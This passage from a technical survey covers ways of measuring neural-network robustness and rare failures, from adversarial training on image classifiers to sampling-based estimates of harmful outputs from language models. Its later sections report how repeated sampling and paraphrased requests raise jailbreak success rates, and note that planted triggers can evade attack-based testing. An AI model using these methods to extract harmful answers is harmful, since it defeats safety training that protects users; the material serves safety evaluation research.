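Their main example is ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy on images with uniform random noise and another on images altered by PGD attacks. With noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, close to 8/255, the noise-trained network scored 99.12% and the adversarially trained one 99.63%. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, the two networks scored 0.0% and 46.34%, respectively.

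The percentages have different denominators. The attack scores cover all test images, whereas the noise scores cover only images that the network labels correctly before anyone adds noise. This matters because the noise-trained network was right on 94.17% of undisturbed images and the adversarially trained one on only 83.83%. Multiplying each noise score by the network's ordinary accuracy gives approximate figures for all test images:

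| Largest noise per pixel value | Noise-trained, initially correct images | Adversarially trained, initially correct images | Noise-trained, all images | Adversarially trained, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.12% | 99.63% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 90.92% | 97.89% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 82.32% | 96.59% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 70.48% | 94.85% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

At the smallest noise level, the noise-trained network makes fewer than half as many errors overall as the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network is better overall only when the noise is at least about three times that level. "For free" is therefore misleading for anyone who expects only mild noise, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. The phrase is fairer when the noise may be larger than the developers planned for.

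Zhang and colleagues score only images that the network initially labels correctly. They criticise Robey and colleagues for including mislabelled images, arguing that a network that keeps giving the same wrong label is not robust in any useful sense. ProbAcc already counts these images as failures, so the objection applies only to scores that reward unchanging labels. Excluding the images raises the score, especially for networks with low ordinary accuracy, and can change which network ranks higher. On initially correct images, PRBench reports a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.01% for the adversarially trained network and 94.9% for the network it is compared with. Over all images, the adversarially trained network scores roughly 82% and the other roughly 89%.

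This objection does not affect the comparison under attack, because 0.0% accuracy means no images were classified correctly, whichever set was used. PRBench also reports accuracy close to zero under AutoAttack for the noise-based methods across its datasets and network designs.

Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness, so training that improves the former tends to help with noise too. Training on noise, however, stops being useful once random perturbations rarely cause errors. In the linear example, that happens when the margin is still a small fraction of what an attacker can overcome.

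Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. Their results somewhat support a weaker version of this claim, because better adversarial training can reduce the accuracy lost through such training. One variant, KL-PGD, trains on perturbations chosen to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible. A network trained this way correctly classified 87.55% of undisturbed images, nearly four percentage points more than with standard adversarial training, and scored 99.63% under the smallest noise and 44.77% under AutoAttack. It still makes more errors than the noise-trained network when noise is mild.

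### A compromise between noise and attacks

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to improve noise robustness by changing adversarial training. Their method finds training examples with a search that mixes gradient steps with random noise, raising the loss while penalising distance from the original image. It then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss, so that extreme cases do not dominate training.

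The justification is a lower bound on the probability that a network withstands noise, which reduces to Markov's inequality. When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The violation probability is therefore at most the average loss under noise divided by 0.69, and lowering the average loss lowers this limit.

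Taken literally, the argument implies that we should train on random noise, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the idealised version of the method converges to that. The version they ran uses weights that vary much less with loss, because the ideal weights would be close to zero for the hardest images. In their version, an example with a loss of 10 gets about 99% of the weight of an example with no loss. In practice, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training with a different search.

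They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 random perturbations per image and with 20-step attacks limited to 8/255:

| Training method | Undisturbed images | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

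The new method gains 0.3 percentage points at the lower noise scale and 3.6 at the higher one, but loses 13.3 under attack. It had the best noise scores of the methods tested across two network designs and two datasets, though its lead over the next-best method at the higher scale ranged from 0.3 to 3.5 points. The noise scores can exceed accuracy on undisturbed images, so they evidently exclude images that the network gets wrong even without noise.

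Removing the weights led to a loss of 3.1 points in one comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but made practically no difference for the other network design on the same data. Because the weights were nearly equal, some of these differences may just be variation between training runs. Most of the drop under attack seems to come from the new search, since the drop was about as large without the weights.

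The noise in these tests is three to six times as large as the change the attacker is allowed to make. Even so, at the lower noise scale, random perturbations fool the new network less than 5% of the time on images it initially classifies correctly, while under attack it classifies only about a third of all images correctly. A method designed to improve robustness to random noise can reduce robustness to attack, and its designers may not notice unless they also test by search.

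### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a violation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the CVaR method and ran increasingly demanding attacks on it. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) in the table compares the labels' scores directly instead of using the usual loss. MART and CLP are two variants of adversarial training.

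| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |
| MART | 54.83% | 53.84% | 49.63% | 46.94% |
| CLP | 54.12% | 53.34% | 51.05% | 49.05% |

A developer who ran only the 20-step PGD attack would have concluded that the CVaR network resists attacks on a third of its images. A different attack with the same number of steps fooled it on all of them. This may be because the usual loss becomes almost flat when a network is very confident, so a gradient search has little to follow, while a difference between scores need not flatten in the same way. The figures alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

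The case also casts some doubt on a result from Robey and colleagues, who found that lowering the tolerance in their method raised accuracy under a PGD attack and reduced ordinary accuracy. They concluded that the method can move between average-case and worst-case performance. PRBench's CVaR network fits this pattern, with lower ordinary accuracy than theirs (89.91% against 93.82%) and far higher accuracy under PGD. But its apparent resistance disappeared under CW, so some of the improvement Robey and colleagues measured may also have been a failure of the attack.

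Weak attacks can also change the ranking of networks. MART looks best of the four under 10-step PGD but falls behind CLP under CW and AutoAttack. Training against a weak attack is risky for the same reason. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained a ResNet-18 against the one-step FGSM attack, and its accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack was only 0.01%. They did not test their own method with AutoAttack, so its accuracy under a stronger search could be lower than the 32.53% they report.

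Testers can estimate worst-case accuracy more closely by running several different attacks and counting an image as resistant only if all of them fail. Each added attack can then lower the measured accuracy toward the true figure but cannot raise it. Because some networks have misleading gradients, it also makes sense to include an attack that works without them, as the AutoAttack suite does.

A failed search still does not prove that there are no violations. The adversarially trained network's 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. Such a limit is probably most informative for ordinary image classifiers, on which researchers have tried many kinds of attack. It is much less informative for a network with a planted trigger, where the loss may show no sign of the failure until the exact trigger is present.

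## How small a violation probability must be and how it can be shown

An attack can fail to find a violation even when violations exist. When nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, a developer may not need to know whether any exist, as long as they are rare enough for the number of inputs the system will handle, called its exposure. A violation probability that looks tiny can still be far too high for a system with large exposure.

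### From exposure to a tolerable probability

If each input is a violation with probability $p$, and $N$ inputs arrive independently, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With $p$ equal to one in a million, a million inputs bring a 63% chance of failure, and ten million make failure nearly certain.

| Violation probability | 10,000 inputs | 1 million inputs | 10 million inputs | 1 billion inputs |
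|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1% | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Real inputs are rarely independent. Successive video frames look alike, so a network that gets one frame wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. If failures come in runs of 100 frames, a violation probability of $10^{-6}$ over ten million frames means a tenth of a run on average. The expected number of bad frames is still ten, but the chance of any failure is about 10%, much lower than if the frames were independent. However the inputs depend on each other, the chance of any failure is never more than $pN$, so a developer can keep that chance small by keeping $pN$ small.

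Safety targets often come as a rate per hour, such as the $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour that Littlewood and Strigini cite. Converting such a rate into a violation probability takes three more numbers:

$$\text{catastrophes per hour} = k \times r \times p \times c$$

Here $k$ is the number of inputs per hour, $r$ is the share of them that fall in the region the property covers, $p$ is the violation probability within that region, and $c$ is the share of violations that end in catastrophe. For a network that gives advice once a second, $k$ is 3,600. If every input is in the region and every violation ends in catastrophe, $p$ must be below about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. If only one input in a thousand is in the region and only one violation in a thousand ends in catastrophe, $p$ can be as high as about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The limit on $p$ differs by a factor of a million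 between these cases, and neither $r$ nor $c$ can be determined from the network alone.

The same failure probability per input leads to far fewer failures over time in a system that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown. If the system had to act once a year, a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand would mean one failed shutdown in 10,000 years on average.

### What clean tests can establish

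Suppose that a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the right distribution and finds no violation. If the violation probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about three billion samples with no violations. A single violation in $n$ samples raises the upper limit on $p$ from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The tester also can't patch the network and keep adding to the same count, because the earlier samples tested a different network.

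The bound gives little assurance if the system will handle as many inputs in service as it did in testing. After $n$ samples without a failure, $p$ could still be $3/n$, in which case the chance of at least one failure in the next $n$ inputs is about 95%. To show that the chance of any failure in service is below 1%, the test needs about 300 times as many inputs as the system will ever handle.

Billions of tests can still be run in minutes if the network is small and a computer can sample the input distribution. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) drew ten billion samples for a property of a six-input network in about three minutes. On image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units, five billion samples took about twenty minutes. A network with about two million parameters processed only five million samples an hour,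 so three billion would take 25 days for one perturbation ball around one image.

Real-world tests run in real time, so three billion failure-free flight hours would take a single aircraft about 342,000 years and a fleet of a thousand about 342 years. This is the core of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument against certifying ultra-reliable software by testing. They also show that the difficulty does not come from choosing too strict a confidence level. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, a given number of failure-free hours justifies only about a 50% chance of getting through the same number again without failure.

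Butler and Finelli argued in the same year that redundancy does not easily solve this problem. Two networks that each fail on one input in 100,000 would fail together on one in ten billion if their failures were independent. If the second network fails on even 1% of the inputs that the first fails on, the joint probability is one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Networks trained on similar data may well share weaknesses, and testing for such rare joint failures again takes a very large number of inputs.

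One reply is that engineers seldom start from ignorance. Suppose that analysis of the design has made them 90% confident that a system has no violations at all. After $n$ clean tests, the chance that the next $n$ inputs are also clean is then at least 97.4%, however the remaining 10% of belief is spread over possible violation probabilities. The chance that the system never fails is at least 90%. Strigini and other researchers later developed arguments of this kind. They improve on the even odds, but nearly all of the assurance comes from the initial 90% confidence, not from the tests.

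Neural networks fall between the two cases. A developer can run billions of tests on computer-generated inputs, but the result applies only to the distribution those inputs were drawn from. A claim about real flights requires either data from real flights or evidence that the generated inputs resemble those that occur in real flights.

### Multi-level splitting

Plain sampling is inefficient when violations are rare, because nearly every sample is a safe input that gives no information about how close the network came to failing. By a simple formula in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020), estimating a violation probability $p$ of $10^{-9}$ to within 50%, with 95% confidence, takes 80 billion samples. The formula somewhat overestimates the number needed, but under any version of it that number grows in proportion to $1/p$.

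Webb and colleagues use an older technique, adaptive multi-level splitting, which makes use of near misses. It needs a score $s(x)$ that is at least 0 exactly when $x$ is a violation. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. With the settings they used on the six-input network, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the stated distribution and compute the score of each.
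2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring 10% reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. The copies spread out over the part of the input space above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level. Once at least 10% of the inputs are violations, set the level to 0 and stop.

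The violation probability is the product of the shares kept at each level. If eight levels each kept 10% and the last kept 30%, the estimate is $0.1^8 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-9}$. The method never has to sample an event rarer than one in ten. Each level takes about ten million runs of the network, so estimating a probability of $10^{-18}$ takes only about twice as many runs as estimating one of $10^{-9}$.

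Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of the six-input network, which predicts whether two vehicles will collide. A formal verifier had shown that 172 of the properties had violations and 328 had none. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Ten billion plain samples found no violation for eight of them. Both methods returned zero for the 328 properties that hold.

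The eight misses show how rare violations can be when they do exist, even with six inputs. The violation fractions in those cases were probably below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so a system with uniformly random inputs would almost never receive a violating input, but the verifier could find one.

For larger networks, there were no correct answers from a verifier to compare with the splitting estimates. On the network with two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were fairly common, so that plain sampling could give a usable figure. There was nothing to check splitting against for the rarest events, where it is most useful.

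### How splitting can miss a violation

The method searches for violations by moving towards higher scores, so it depends on the score rising along the way. Suppose the score rises gently over most of the input space towards a harmless peak at −0.1. The violations are in a pocket elsewhere that makes up one millionth of the space and is surrounded by low scores.

There is a 99% chance that all 10,000 initial draws miss the pocket. If they do, the survivors gather around the harmless peak. They can't reach the pocket later, because the method rejects small steps away from the peak, which lead to low scores. The levels rise slowly towards −0.1, and each one divides the running estimate by ten.

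Without a stopping rule, this would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen cutoff and report zero. In this example, with a cutoff of $10^{-9}$, they would report zero even though the true probability is $10^{-6}$. Three million plain samples would have had a 95% chance of finding the pocket.

A smaller cutoff doesn't help, because it limits only what the estimate could have become, and the true probability can be higher by any factor. This is true even of the cutoff of about $10^{-109}$ that Webb and colleagues used in one experiment on handwritten digits. Repeating the run is not a reliable check either. They drew their error bars from 30 runs, and in the pocket example, there is a 74% probability that all 30 would miss the pocket. The runs would then agree perfectly, which would make the wrong estimate look precise.

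In theory, the method's estimates are right on average, but only if its random walks sample perfectly from the region above each level. Longer walks come closer to this, and the CIFAR-10 images needed longer walks than the digit images did. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a walk was long enough.

A positive estimate proves that violations exist, because the method has found some. An estimate of zero does not set an upper bound on their probability, just as a failed attack does not. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss violations whose probability under the input distribution is below the cutoff or zero. They recommend it mainly for inputs that arise by chance.

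### What later estimators require

Zhao lists 15 papers since 2019 that measure probabilistic robustness. One uses a variant of splitting called "last particle", and another guides the random moves with gradients, which can speed up the search. Both methods still need the random moves to reach every important group of violations.

Other papers on the list use plain sampling with a general-purpose error bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality. These guarantees assume only that the samples are drawn independently from the stated distribution, but they can require very many samples when violations are rare. In its basic form, Hoeffding's inequality requires about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ clean samples to show at 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. The $3/n$ rule requires three billion, because it uses the fact that a long run of clean samples is unlikely unless $p$ is small.

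Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution under which violations are common, then weights each input by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Suppose a network's single input follows the standard bell curve, and the network fails whenever that input exceeds 6. The violation probability is about $10^{-9}$. If the tester moves the centre of the bell curve to 6, half of the draws are violations, and 10,000 draws are enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of about 3% of its value.

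Suppose the network also fails below −5, and the tester doesn't know it. The true violation probability is then about 290 times higher, but the shifted distribution practically never produces an input below −5, so the tester still gets an estimate of $10^{-9}$ with a standard error of 3%. If such an input did appear, its weight would be about $10^{21}$, and it would dominate the average.

Bai and colleagues deal with this by searching for every "dominating point", roughly the most probable violation in each part of the violating set. An optimiser finds the most probable violation overall, excludes everything beyond a flat boundary through that point, and searches what is left. It repeats these steps until the remaining region contains no violations. The tester then samples around all the points found.

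The guarantee requires inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, a piecewise linear model (such as a ReLU network or random forest), and a search that finds every dominating point. Even then, the theorem establishes only that the required number of samples does not grow exponentially as the event becomes rarer. It gives no upper bound for a particular network.

The last condition is also close to what a complete verifier does. An optimiser that can prove that no violation remains outside the excluded parts could have been used at the start to check whether any violation existed. When the search finishes, importance sampling is a good way to supplement a verifier's answer with an estimate of how often violations occur. The search will probably not finish on networks too large to verify, so the tester can only hope that nothing important is missing.

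### Sound bounds and how tight they are

Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods, whose bounds always hold, from "probably sound" ones, whose bounds hold with a stated probability. Marzari and colleagues' approximate counter is "probably sound", and its intervals for five of the ACAS Xu networks are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a violation fraction of $10^{-3}$ from one of $10^{-9}$.

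Sound methods have become much faster. On a robustness study of ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues' verifier took 21 seconds on average, where an earlier tool had taken 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. On a new benchmark about income prediction, with at most eight inputs, it solved seven of eight problems within an hour. Speed has not brought much precision, though. Li and colleagues report bounds on property φ2 for nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, four of which are shown here:

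| ACAS Xu network | Violation probability is at least | and at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% | 1.53% | 47 s |
| 4-1 | 0.005% | 3.83% | 155 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01% | 7.64% | 386 s |
| 3-1 | 2.79% | 7.67% | 190 s |

ProbStar, a competing tool, gave wider intervals than Li and colleagues' method on all nine networks, and a basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide.

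A lower limit can be enough to reject a network. Network 3-1 violates the property on at least 2.79% of these inputs, which would rule it out under any demanding target. The upper limits are too high to show that a network meets such a target. The lowest of them, 1.53%, is about 15 million times $10^{-9}$, and roughly 200 random samples with no violations would establish the same limit at 95% confidence.

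A bound that is certain is preferable in principle, but reducing the chance of a wrong statistical bound from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many clean samples. A sound method that stops at 1.53% therefore has little to offer a tester who can draw a few million samples. Its bound is also not completely certain, because Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors when they add up probabilities. In single precision, a number format common on graphics cards, $1 - 10^{-9}$ rounds to exactly 1.

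More computing time won't easily close the gap. The undecided boxes lie along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. In five dimensions, halving their width halves the undecided probability but takes about 16 times as many boxes. Going from 1.53% to $10^{-9}$ would take 24 halvings and nearly $10^{29}$ times as many boxes. This estimate assumes that the border runs through a fairly probable part of the input space. If there are no violations, or if they all lie far in the tails of the distribution, box-splitting can reach a very small upper limit much sooner.

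Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, avoid boxes. Their method splits on whether the input to a hidden unit's ReLU is negative. Once enough units are settled, the network is exactly linear on each piece. The number of pieces then depends on the hidden units more than on the number of inputs, which suits images. The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes, taking the better of Wang and Tsiotras's two variants:

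| Networks | Inputs | Wang and Tsiotras | Boetius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% | 92% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 100% | 33% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 57% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 33% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 57% | 7% |

These networks are much larger than ACAS Xu, but the question was only whether the network behaves correctly with a probability of at least 95%. That allows a violation probability of up to 5%, which is 50 million times $10^{-9}$.

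The certificates are also statistical in practice. Computing the exact probability of each piece can be slow in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. But 180 random samples of the network's own output, with no violations among them, would establish the 95% threshold at that confidence without any splitting. The method would have a clearer advantage if it computed the probability of each piece exactly. As they ran it, its main contribution is probably to show that splitting on hidden units can work for probabilities at all.

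Weng and colleagues' PROVEN certificates are one kind of sound bound that can reach very small probabilities, because their limit on the violation probability shrinks exponentially with the square of the safety margin. Lowering that limit from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$ increases the required margin by only about half, from 4.3 to 6.4 in units of $\varepsilon\|a\|_2$. If a network's margin is large enough, the stronger guarantee takes no more computation than the weaker one.

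The certificate assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. At a violation probability of $10^{-9}$, even a slight correlation between pixels could matter more than anything in the calculation. The certificate also describes noise around a known clean image, but a camera in use provides only the noisy image.

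## Rare failures in language models and hidden triggers

An image classifier gives the same label whenever it receives the same image, so each input either is or is not a violation. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next.

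### A failure probability for every prompt

Each prompt $x$ has its own failure probability $p(x)$, the chance that a single random answer to it breaks the property. If prompts follow a distribution $D$, the violation probability is the average of these:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$$

A worst-case guarantee would require $p(x)$ to be exactly zero for every prompt, which ordinary sampling makes impossible. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any harmful text of finite length has some chance of following any prompt. Unless developers exclude unlikely tokens or filter the answers, the closest they can get to a worst-case guarantee is an upper limit on $p(x)$ that holds for all prompts.

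The violation fraction also transfers poorly to language models. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. The fraction that cause a failure is well defined, but nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. Text has no natural equivalent of volume, so a tester has to choose a distribution over prompts.

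In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct a distribution of prompts. They draw a random point from a bell curve in many dimensions, map it into the space where a separate model represents tokens, and use the nearest tokens as the prompt. They then apply a form of multi-level splitting to the random points. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

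For a claim about actual use, $D$ has to be the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people who use the same model for different work can face different failure probabilities. Zhao also distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that measure how often faults matter. In a classic study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Testing a model on prompts chosen for their difficulty can show that it has faults, but doesn't measure the failure rate for ordinary users.

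### Asking the same question again

Someone who gets a refusal can simply ask again. Over $k$ independent answers to the same prompt, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p(x))^k$. Averaged over prompts, this becomes

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(1-p(x))^k\big]$$

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this formula, which depends on both the average failure probability and how the probabilities vary across prompts. If the model has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, 1,000 tries per prompt will produce a failure on almost all of them. If it instead always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the average is the same, but 1,000 tries will produce failures on only that 1%, and more tries won't add any others.

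Real models fall somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, to describe how the failure rate varies across prompts. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 has a mean of 1% but puts most prompts very close to zero. With 1,000 tries per prompt, an attacker would break about 37% of prompts, and breaking half would take about 10,000 tries per prompt. An attacker who drew a fresh prompt for each of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

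Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect on 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they compared the answer the model produces by always taking the likeliest token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A second model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one predictable answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
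|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column and differ by ten percentage points in the second.

The second column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge is more accurate, since false alarms could affect at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers if they were equally common on all requests. Unless the judge is much less accurate on other models' answers, false alarms cannot explain most of the 74.0%.

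To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make harmful answers common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, then reweight the answers to match the original model. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead. They tested their method on events as rare as $10^{-9}$. Once the altered model was trained, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs for GPT-2 events rarer than $10^{-7}$. To know the true probabilities, they needed small models and easily checked events, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

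The wording of a request also greatly affects how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. The smallest estimates are not very reliable because importance sampling can miss a common route to a failure, but plain sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases produced harmful answers more quickly. Trying 25 wordings is a very weak search, yet in this case it found one with an estimated failure probability about 200,000 times as high as the original's.

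### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

A developer can test perhaps a thousand prompts before release, while users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest failure probability among many prompts from the highest ones in a small test:

1. Draw a few hundred prompts and estimate the failure probability $p$ of each.
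2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. If the scores behave this way, the failure probability $Q(n)$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds follows a power law:

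$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

where the fit determines the positive constants $C$ and $c$.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by two thirds again, so the forecast failure probability is about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. No prompt in the test came close to 1.7%. But the forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been $10^{-4.5}$, about a third as large, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been 0.3%.

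Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 in one experiment. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method assumes all the scores, not just the highest ones, follow a bell curve.

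| Forecast | Jones and colleagues | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method does better with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

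Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested a harmful answer. The average error for the highest failure probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

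The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues later made accurate forecasts for "unseen" requests, but they randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests between the test set and the forecast set. Nearly every unseen request was a rewording of one in the test set, so their results are weak evidence of how well such forecasts work for new topics.

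### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from measured failure probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether we can use a model's inner workings to estimate how rare a failure is, even if nobody can find an example. They tested methods for estimating how often a small model would produce a particular next token when given prompts drawn at random from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. The model always output its most likely token, so only the prompts were random. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

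Wu and Hilton compared two families of estimators. One of them, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target token. One version uses gradients to favour tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position in the prompt separately. Another takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can also find combinations of tokens that make the target more likely.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a token without finding a prompt that produces it. Its better version records the model's internal activations just before the output on $n$ random prompts. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the token. It then treats the parts as independent and combines each first part with every second part. With $n = 65{,}536$, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate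 is the share of them that would produce the token.

Importance sampling did better on average, and both families beat plain sampling. The gradient version did best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The comparison is less certain for the rarest tokens, because Wu and Hilton obtained the true values from 4.3 billion random prompts, and only about four of those would produce a token with probability $10^{-9}$.

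Activation extrapolation remains of interest because it could help with ARC's plan to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. With importance sampling, this plan amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which can't improve the model when the search finds no failures. Even then, activation extrapolation could give an estimate above zero for training to reduce.

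A model that computes SHA-256 shows how importance sampling can miss a probability that is easy to estimate another way. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the digits as random coin flips gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$. Whether similar shortcuts exist for the failures that matter in trained networks is an open question, and the experiments on small models do not settle it.

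Later work has made progress on parts of the problem:

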